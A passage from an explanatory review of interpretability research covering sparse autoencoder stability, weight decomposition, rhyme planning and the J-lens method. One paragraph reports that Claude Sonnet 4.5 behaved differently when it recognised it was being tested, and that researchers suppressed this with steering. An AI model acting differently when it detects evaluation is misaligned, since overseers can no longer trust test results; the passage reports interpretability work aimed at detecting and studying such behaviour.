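| Sparsity rule | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
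|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge on activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| top 32 | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| top 64 | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The autoencoder with the original penalty on activation was the most reproducible but explained the least. It may leave out the parts of the vectors that different runs would represent differently. More training did not solve the problem for the top-64 autoencoders, in which about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

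The threshold is fairly generous, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length. A stricter threshold would lower the percentage of features counted as stable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a more demanding standard, in which features must pair up one to one and match in both the encoder and the decoder. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

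Features that recur tend to matter more. Removing a set of stable features from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features.

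Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs point in different directions but occupy similar subspaces. The subspace that best fitted one run's unstable features also fitted those of other runs well. The hotel-review example had the same ambiguity, because its axes could be rotated.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 had their own directions and 20 were crowded into a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. The directions they learned for the crowded features recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly, although the autoencoders recovered the shared region.

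Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is also too large to be a compact module for any one capability. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features fill 59% to 65% of the available space, or roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. It is therefore safer to train several autoencoders and distrust conclusions that depend on a feature found in only one. They also built new dictionaries from features that recurred across runs. These explained almost as much variance as ordinary dictionaries, but making them requires training several autoencoders first.

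### Untrained networks and simple rivals

A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the resulting features had interpretability scores similar to those from trained models in several of the settings tested. An untrained network still gives each token its own vector, so a feature can respond to one word and get a sensible label even though the network has learned nothing.

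Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly initialised GPT-2. Some features again scored highly for interpretability, but a much smaller share were stable. Checking stability across seeds therefore detects a failure that can be missed when looking only at labels. It does not confirm that a label is right, because the same error could occur in every run of an autoencoder.

Sparse autoencoders also need to be compared with simpler methods. In one set of experiments, classifiers that used autoencoder features did better than classifiers that used the model's representation of the last token. But the features came from the whole text, and when Kantamneni and other researchers let the simpler classifiers combine information from all the tokens too, much of the advantage disappeared.

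The gap was larger in a test of steering. CLaS-Bench measures whether an intervention makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. A simple method, which takes the difference between the model's average representations for different languages and adds it to the residual stream, scored 84.5. The same calculation with sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two methods intervened at different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole difference. But anyone who only wants to change the output language has good reason to try the simple method first.

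Some of the damage from an intervention can come from imperfect reconstruction. If a researcher edits the activations from $z$ to $z'$ and gives the model the new reconstruction, the model also loses everything that the dictionary failed to capture. Adding only the intended change avoids this:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

This keeps the unexplained part of $h$ and so separates the feature's effect from the reconstruction error, though it doesn't repair a poor feature.

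### Practical tasks or full understanding

Researchers disagree about what to do with methods that produce useful explanations but leave much out. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for pragmatic interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe this as choosing measurable tasks that resemble the safety problems of future models and using whatever works on them, including methods that don't involve looking inside the network. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers didn't need to fully understand how the model recognised tests to suppress this recognition with a steering direction and see how the model behaved without it.

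Leo Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, argued in the same year for ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer the whole model. If researchers explain only part of a network, a dangerous mechanism could be in the rest, and success on today's tasks would not rule that out. Gao proposed starting with loose measures of how good features and circuits are, improving the methods until they do well on those measures, and then adopting stricter ones. He accepted that current tools were far from adequate.

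The disagreement depends partly on whether today's tasks are good stand-ins for future dangers. A steering method that works on a model that recognises tests might fail on one whose recognition is harder to detect. The ambitious approach avoids that weakness only if its explanations are nearly complete. A replacement model that changes the most likely next token on half of all prompts cannot be used to rule out a mechanism. This is a strong reason not to treat current dictionaries as a safety guarantee, though better ones may be possible.

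Barez and colleagues do not choose between the two programmes. They rate the ambitious approach as more robust to deception and the pragmatic one as quicker to have an impact and easier to scale. They advise treating sparse autoencoder features as one workable approximation, not as the true parts of the model, and considering supervised methods when the concept of interest is already known.

Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known property, and with a direction taken straight from the representations to control one. A dictionary is more worthwhile when researchers can reuse it for many questions or want to discover something they did not know to look for, such as a feature for a journal's volume number and founding year adding up to a number that ends in 5. Grammar, a named fact and a dangerous topic are all known targets, so this advice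 favours using labelled examples to separate them.

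## Splitting the weights into components

A transcoder's features belong to a substitute network, not the model. The substitute usually has many more units than the layer it replaces, so it can compute things the layer cannot, and it may reach the right output by a different method. A researcher with an accurate label for every feature would still have to find which of the model's weights perform the corresponding computation before editing them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the model's weights into parts that add up to the original. Adding together any selection of these parts gives weights that the original network could have had. Merullo and colleagues also split weight matrices, but into fixed directions ranked by average curvature. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues find the directions through training and use a separate function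 to predict which parts the network needs for each input.

The method went through two earlier versions, both from 2025. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part was a full set of weights for the whole network, so 100 parts needed 100 times the network's memory. Researchers also had to fix in advance how many parts an input could use, and they chose those parts with gradient estimates, which are often inaccurate. It worked on toy networks, but only for a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to much smaller parts and tested which ones an input needs by removing random amounts of the others. It recovered the known mechanisms of the same toy networks and of two harder ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic version to a toy transformer and to GPT-2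 small, though it used only two sentences for GPT-2. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the most damaging removals instead of using random ones, and Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a complete language model.

### What counts as a part

The smallest parts are rank-one matrices, which the researchers call subcomponents. A subcomponent $u_i v_i^\top$ measures how far its input lies along one direction, $v_i$, and writes the result along another, $u_i$. Each weight matrix becomes

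$$W = \sum_i u_i v_i^\top + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The two-neuron network shows how the choice of parts depends on the data. Its neurons are $n_1 = g - c$ and $n_2 = g + c$, where $g$ is grammatical number and $c$ is the city. Two of the ways to split the matrix that computes them are

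$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The split in the middle has one subcomponent for number and one for city, while the split on the right has one for each neuron. Suppose nine in ten sentences mention no landmark, so $c = 0$ for them. These sentences require only the number subcomponent in the middle split, but both subcomponents in the split by neuron. Sentences with a landmark require both subcomponents in the middle split but only one in the split by neuron, because one neuron is always at zero. The middle split therefore uses an average of 1.1 subcomponents per sentence and the split by neuron uses 1.9, so a method designed to use few subcomponents will separate number from city. If every sentence mentioned a landmark, the same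 method would split the weights by neuron.

### Removing the rest in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements. The subcomponents should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each subcomponent should be simple. The fourth and strictest requirement is that wholly or partly removing any combination of the subcomponents an input doesn't need should leave the output unchanged.

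To decide what an input needs, they train a second network, the causal importance function. It takes in the model's internal vectors and predicts a value $\gamma_i$ for every subcomponent on every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

$$m_i = \gamma_i + (1 - \gamma_i)\,r_i, \qquad 0 \le r_i \le 1$$

and compares the model's predictions with and without the masks. A needed subcomponent always has a mask of 1. An unneeded one can have any mask from 0 to 1, depending on $r_i$. The remainder $\Delta$ always counts as unneeded.

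Allowing every combination rules out using both splits in one decomposition. Suppose a decomposition of the two-neuron network contained all four subcomponents above. Every sentence would need only one of them, either the number subcomponent or a single neuron's subcomponent, which looks better than either split alone. But the four add up to $2W$, so $\Delta$ would have to be $-W$. For a plural subject with no landmark, the number subcomponent gives the correct activations, (1, 1). Switching on $\Delta$ as well gives (0, 0) and erases the number, so this decomposition fails the test.

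Random masks can miss rare combinations that make the predictions much worse. Suppose 200 unneeded subcomponents each shift the score of some token by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel and the typical error is about 0.04. If the masks keep every upward shift and remove every downward one, the error is 1. In the adversarial version, gradient ascent is used to search for such combinations by repeatedly adjusting the $r_i$ to make the predictions worse, while the rest of the training is meant to keep the predictions the same.

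The example also shows that an unrestricted search would be too strict, because it could make almost any decomposition look bad by lining up all the interference between features on one input. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the same $r_i$ for every text in a batch, so the search has to find flaws that affect many texts.

Leaving out the constants used for averaging, the full loss is

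$$\beta_1 D_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{rand}} + \beta_3 \sum_i s_i + \beta_4 \sum_i s_i \log_2(1 + s_i) + \beta_5 \|\Delta\|^2$$

Here $D_{\text{adv}}$ and $D_{\text{rand}}$ are the changes in the model's predictions (measured as KL divergences) under adversarial and random masks, and the $\beta$s are coefficients. The term $s_i$ is the sum of $\gamma_i^p$ over all tokens. At the small $p$ used at the end of training, $s_i$ is roughly the number of tokens that need subcomponent $i$.

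The term with the logarithm encourages simplicity. A rank-one matrix can perform two unrelated computations, such as one when its input is positive and another when it is negative. If 1,000 tokens need such a subcomponent, this term is about 9,970. Splitting the subcomponent into two that 500 tokens each need lowers the term to about 8,970 in total, while the term before it stays at 1,000.

### A small model in 10,000 parts

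Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, then decomposed all 24 of its attention and feed-forward matrices. They provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, a token needs 205, or 2.1% of those in use. The last column of the table shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

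| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| needed ones, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| needed ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The decomposed model writes text similar to the original's, but the 205 subcomponents leave out some of what the original learned late in training.

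The decomposition does much worse when an adversary searches for harmful masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can move the predictions further from the original than even guessing would. Bushnaq and colleagues say they want more robustness than this but don't know how much is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals researchers are likely to make in practice.

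They also compared the decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. At equal sparsity, the decomposition raised the loss less, whichever of three ways they used to count active parts. But the decomposition had an advantage, because it was trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the best ones did better than the decomposition, but only under the conditions used in their training. The table shows how much each method raised the loss. "Original inputs" means that each substitute layer receives what it would in the intact model, and "altered inputs" means that it receives the results of the earlier substitutes.

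| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| weight decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

If a transcoder fails when its inputs are slightly more accurate than usual, it has learned to correct the errors of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its own layer. This is good evidence for the complaint that a substitute can produce the right output in the wrong way. The decomposition's best accuracy is lower than the transcoders', but it performs about the same in each test.

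### Splitting and different seeds

The features in a dictionary tend to split when researchers make the dictionary larger, but the subcomponents in the weight decomposition did not. The decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents (by a stricter count than the one that gives 10,000) whether the number available was half the original, the same, double or quadruple, while the transcoders used nearly all their available features.

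A second test supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues measured what share of features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, meaning a cosine above 0.5 between the directions they write to. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for the weight decomposition. But few subcomponents may have had even one close match, which would also make the second figure low. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine between a subcomponent's writing direction and the nearest one in another run was 0.48. For whole subcomponents, including the directions they read from, it was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, or 0.61 if they were cross-layer.

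Runs with different seeds therefore produce similar numbers of subcomponents, but the subcomponents themselves are much less consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has many equally faithful decompositions, in which case different seeds need not agree. They may be right, but then it is risky to call any one subcomponent a mechanism of the model based on a single run.

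### One behaviour in several attention heads

Dictionary methods have had difficulty with attention, but a weight decomposition treats attention matrices like any others. How strongly a token with vector $x$ attends to an earlier token with vector $y$ depends on a query matrix applied to $x$ and a key matrix applied to $y$. If we leave out scaling and an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, the attention score in head $h$ is

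$$\sum_{i,j} (v_i \cdot x)\,(u_i^h \cdot u_j^h)\,(v_j \cdot y)$$

where $i$ runs over the query subcomponents, $j$ over the key subcomponents, and $u_i^h$ is the section of $u_i$ that belongs to that head. Since every $u_i$ has a section for each head, one pair of subcomponents can produce the same behaviour in several heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues found such a pair in the second layer. It makes tokens attend to the ones just before them, and nearly every token needs both members. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Someone looking for the "previous-token head" would have found the one head that attends to recent tokens most strongly and missed the others.

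The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and words such as "and". Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text.

A more specialised query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", and not after "she" or "they". Two key subcomponents respond to those earlier words. This roughly matches the grammatical category of dummy subjects, which in English includes "it" and "there". But the query-key pair for "it" also responds to "it is mine", where "it" refers to something, and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for these pairs comes from the weights and from examples, not from removing the subcomponents.

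### A pronoun and a bracket

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues lowered the importance values as far as they could while an adversary tried to spoil the prediction. This left 150 subcomponents, with two main paths. One starts at "princess" and uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that she is female to "lost". The other starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

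Removing the attention subcomponent at the end of the "princess" path from the full model changed the top prediction to "his", which is still a pronoun but has the wrong gender. This is half of a double dissociation. The other half would require removing the path from "lost" and finding that the model still assigns higher probability to female words but no longer predicts a pronoun.

Of the 150 subcomponents in the graph for the "princess" sentence, 95 also appear at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown", but those that carry femaleness do not. One subcomponent on the female path also responds to text unrelated to women, perhaps especially scientific text, so removing it would affect more than how the model handles gender.

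The number of subcomponents needed depends heavily on the adversary. When the researchers switched off as many as they could without an adversary, six subcomponents were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. The same six also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But an adversary that switched some of the others back on could push the probability below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the graph of 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this weakness, because their discoverers tested them only with everything else removed.

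The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, and most of the other 144 presumably stop competing predictions from taking over. Some may be there only because the search was too harsh. With a single sentence, the adversary doesn't share masks across many texts, so it has more opportunity to exploit chance interference. The researchers did limit it to subcomponents that the sentence used.

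The model can also close an angle bracket, assigning ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing two feed-forward subcomponents together lowered this to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions towards other closing marks, such as a round bracket. Evidently the model still predicted a closing mark but no longer reliably chose the right kind. Removing the third layer's attention outputs from the same graph had a similar effect. The distinction between predicting a closing mark and choosing the right one is finer than the one between grammar and meaning.

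### An edit by hand

A subcomponent has separate reading and writing directions, so a researcher can change its effect without changing what triggers it. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to a colon elsewhere. They gave one of these subcomponents a new writing direction that raises the score of the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

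The edit made "o" much more likely in the right places but also changed predictions elsewhere. The researchers measured these side effects in the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and in unrelated text. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same matrix, to make the same change with as few side effects as possible. Adapters trained on only 10 examples did better than the hand edit near emoticons but worse on unrelated text. Those trained on 947 examples did better on both.

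The researchers admit that they picked a favourable case and that this was the first editing technique they tried. The edit needs no further training, which could help when labelled examples are scarce. The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, though, because the researchers used the same subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples. Locating the right tokens may prove more useful than rewriting the weights by hand.

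### Whether the parts form larger units

None of these subcomponents is a submodel for grammar or for facts. To find larger units, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents, including ones from different layers, into components. The grouping minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_j\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_j)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $n_j$ is the number of tokens that need group $j$, $r_j$ is the number of subcomponents in it, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of large groups. A token needs a group if it needs any member.

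Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so $\log_2 k$ is about 13.3, and two subcomponents are each needed on 1,000 tokens, 900 of which they share. Keeping them separate takes $2{,}000 \times (13.3 + \alpha)$ bits. Merging them takes $1{,}100 \times (13.3 + 2\alpha)$ bits, which is fewer for any $\alpha$ below about 60. If they shared only 100 tokens, merging would save bits only for $\alpha$ below about 0.7.

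This rule joins subcomponents that matter on the same tokens, so it produces narrow groups. One component combines three subcomponents from two layers that all respond to opening angle brackets. The rule gives no reason to group them with the subcomponents for "there is", which matter on other tokens, although a linguist might call both syntax. It also compares importance only on the same token, so it can miss a circuit whose parts act on different words. The researchers did not tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

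A researcher could instead remove every subcomponent with a grammatical label. Bushnaq and colleagues mention erasing knowledge of biology this way as a possible use, but they did not try it. A decomposition that withstood adversarial removal would suit this well, because deleting the biology subcomponents should then not affect how the model handles other text. The researcher would have to keep subcomponents that the model uses on almost every token. For example, the query subcomponent for recent tokens helps close brackets and directs attention to punctuation, so it doesn't belong to any one capability.

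The evidence on facts comes from the stochastic version. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first feed-forward layer, they found two subcomponents that were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one active only on "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on unrelated examples. The model could still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for golf's most famous athlete, so the link from golf to Woods survived, which is consistent with the reversal curse.

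That resembles a removable fact, but two sentences are too few to identify one. A subcomponent that helps the model recognise the name "Woods" would look just like one that stores his sport. Christensen and Smith also warn that a decomposition based on so little text can write new computations into unused parts of the weights. They added a loss to discourage this but did not use adversarial masks.

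Bushnaq and colleagues list several other limits. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. They also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, so they use rank and frequency as stand-ins.

The largest gap is scale. DeepSeek-V3, the model in which Acevedo and colleagues separated syntax from meaning, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the model decomposed here, which is so small that closing brackets may be one of the few tasks it does well. The method also needs a large causal importance function. Going by its published dimensions, this function has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the decomposed model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger function.

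## Plans for words not yet written

Most of the features and weight components described so far help a model choose its next word, but a model may also represent a word it will write much later. We can call that representation a plan if it affects what the model writes in the meantime. A plan is an intention in a modest sense, because the model doesn't have to want anything and the plan may last only until the end of a line.

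Rhyming couplets are convenient for studying plans. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so researchers know where the planned word will come and roughly how it will sound.

### What a probe cannot show

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", and a probe on the line break after it correctly predicts that the second line will end in "night". The probe may only be detecting the sound of "fright", which attention has copied to the line break. The model may not compute the rhyme until the end of the second line, when it attends back to "fright".

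*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. Forward planning creates an early representation of a later word, and backward planning uses it to choose the words in between. To test forward planning, an experimenter can alter the representation before the second line begins and see whether the line ends differently. But altering it at the word "fright" is much like changing the prompt, which would also change the ending in a model that improvised its rhymes. A change in the words before the rhyme is better evidence of a plan, unless it comes from a change of topic.

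### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word and, through features that respond to comparisons, to the word "like". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the sound and the topic combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

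When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line-break token.

They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line ending in "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

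The injections show what these features can do, but not how often the model plans without an injection. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the sound of "grab it" reached the line break or why the end of the second line drew on the information there.

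### Planning in open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method to look for planning in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten groups of rhyming words and averaged a model's representations over 85 first lines for each group. To steer from one rhyme to another, they added 1.5 times the difference between the two groups' averages at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words that rhyme with "night".

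To check whether the middle of a line leads to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance. Steered lines led to their new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. They conclude that planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

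The rhyme results have another possible explanation. "Night", "light" and "bright" share a theme as well as a sound, so the steering direction may also have made the model write about light. A line about something golden could easily end in "light" even if the model had not chosen that word in advance.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers wrote questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and, at the question mark, steered the model towards the other noun. In all 23 models, this changed the answer and shifted the choice between "a" and "an". The article depends on the sound of the next word and carries almost no information about the topic, so the model must already have had some representation of the noun. This is good evidence of planning, but only over a very short distance.

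In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether models use the information at the line break. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, on average about eight tokens away. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. But in ordinary text, probes for a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

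Ma and Rui then replaced the vectors at one token with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme, such as "a sudden sense of fear" instead of "a sudden sense of fright". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the vectors at every layer.

| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
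| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break, though the probes could detect the rhyme there in all three of the largest models. Replacing the vectors one layer at a time showed that the last word of the first line lost its influence around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break gained influence. Five attention heads carried out most of this transfer. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for replacing the whole vector at the best layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

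The two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues could also steer every model at the last word of the first line, but found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Size alone can't explain this, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui counted only final rhymes, so their results don't rule out that Qwen and Llama use the rhyme while writing the middle of the line. Those models may attend to the first line whenever they need the rhyme. The effect in Gemma-3-27B doesn't prove that the model has already chosen a word, because the line break might pass on only the sound. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Haiku are more specific evidence of a chosen word.

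### Words a model is disposed to say

To read such words directly from a model's middle layers, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change in a middle layer affects what the model says, both immediately and later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its value after the last layer at the same or a later token, the method computes

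$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where the average is over pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the model's last matrix, gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The more strongly a vector points along the direction for "fight", the more it disposes the model, on average, to say "fight" at some point. Geva and colleagues read words from middle layers by applying the last matrix directly, which amounts to assuming that $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

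Averaging over prompts separates a general disposition to say a word from effects that depend on one kind of prompt. Suppose a small step along one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 3, but only when the prompt asks for a capital, as 1 in 100 prompts does. An equal step along another direction raises it by 1 in every prompt. The average effects are 0.03 and 1, so the J-lens direction for "Paris" lies close to the second direction.

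Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all vectors that are sums of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They don't define it as a subspace because the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, and the J-lens directions together can span the whole residual stream. To split a representation, they find a sum of this kind that approximates it well and treat the rest as lying outside the J-space. The J-lens directions work like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that each direction is already labeled with a word.

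They also used the lens on a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the model's vectors. For example, a vector with 3 units of the "fight" direction and 0.5 of "light" would now have 0.5 and 3, with everything outside those two directions unchanged. The model then ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word had therefore influenced the word before it, though this is a single example.

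### Report and reasoning

Other experiments tested whether the same directions affect what a model reports and how it reasons. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This is partly a result of the method, which identifies directions by their effects on the model's words.

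The reasoning tests are more informative because the exchanged word is not the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, exchanges like this gave the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The exchange could have changed the answer directly if the J-lens direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". But exchanging the middle step took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer did, which suggests the model used the middle step to work out the answer.

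The researchers tested whether the rest of the representation would work as well. They represented the same concepts without the lens by averaging the model's vectors over suitable prompts, then split each average into a J-space part and a remainder and swapped each part separately. In the naming task, a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the reasoning task, the new answer had to rank first.

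| What they exchanged | Naming an item | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 59% | 61% |
| remainder | 5% | 28% |
| remainder, with the concept's J-lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the representations' variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the reasoning task. For the model's vectors as a whole, the share never exceeded 10%. A small part of the representation therefore had most of the effect on these answers, and a researcher who measured only explained variance would have dismissed it.

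Much of what the model does with the same information bypasses the J-space. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. The model can evidently use the language of a passage without the J-space representation it needs to name that language.

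Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the intact model was likely to output next. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step almost to zero but hardly affected judgements about grammar and sentiment. A double dissociation would also need an ablation that impairs those judgements but hardly affects accuracy on the questions.

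In its summary, Anthropic lists simple factual recall among the abilities that don't need the J-space, but the results vary with the test. Ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, but performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell below that of the unablated Haiku 4.5. The difference resembles the gap between recognising and recalling a fact. It might also arise because the ablation removes directions that lead to particular words, which would do most harm when the model has no list of answers to choose from.

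### Objections to calling it a workspace

The name comes from global workspace theory, in which the brain has many specialised processors working separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace broadcasts it to them. Gurnee and colleagues found some structural similarities in the model. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, which would help many later parts read them. The theory also has information entering the workspace suddenly. When the researchers gave the model a blend of two country names, the early layers represented the two roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, the representation usually settled close to one country or the other.

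Other parts of the theory have no clear counterpart. The researchers didn't find separate specialised processors, and a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass through its layers. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the Anthropic report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, when they began their commentary. Both helped develop the theory, so not all of its similarities to the J-space were independently tested predictions.

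The division between flexible and automatic tasks may also be circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true whatever the experiments found. The researchers admit that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need it.

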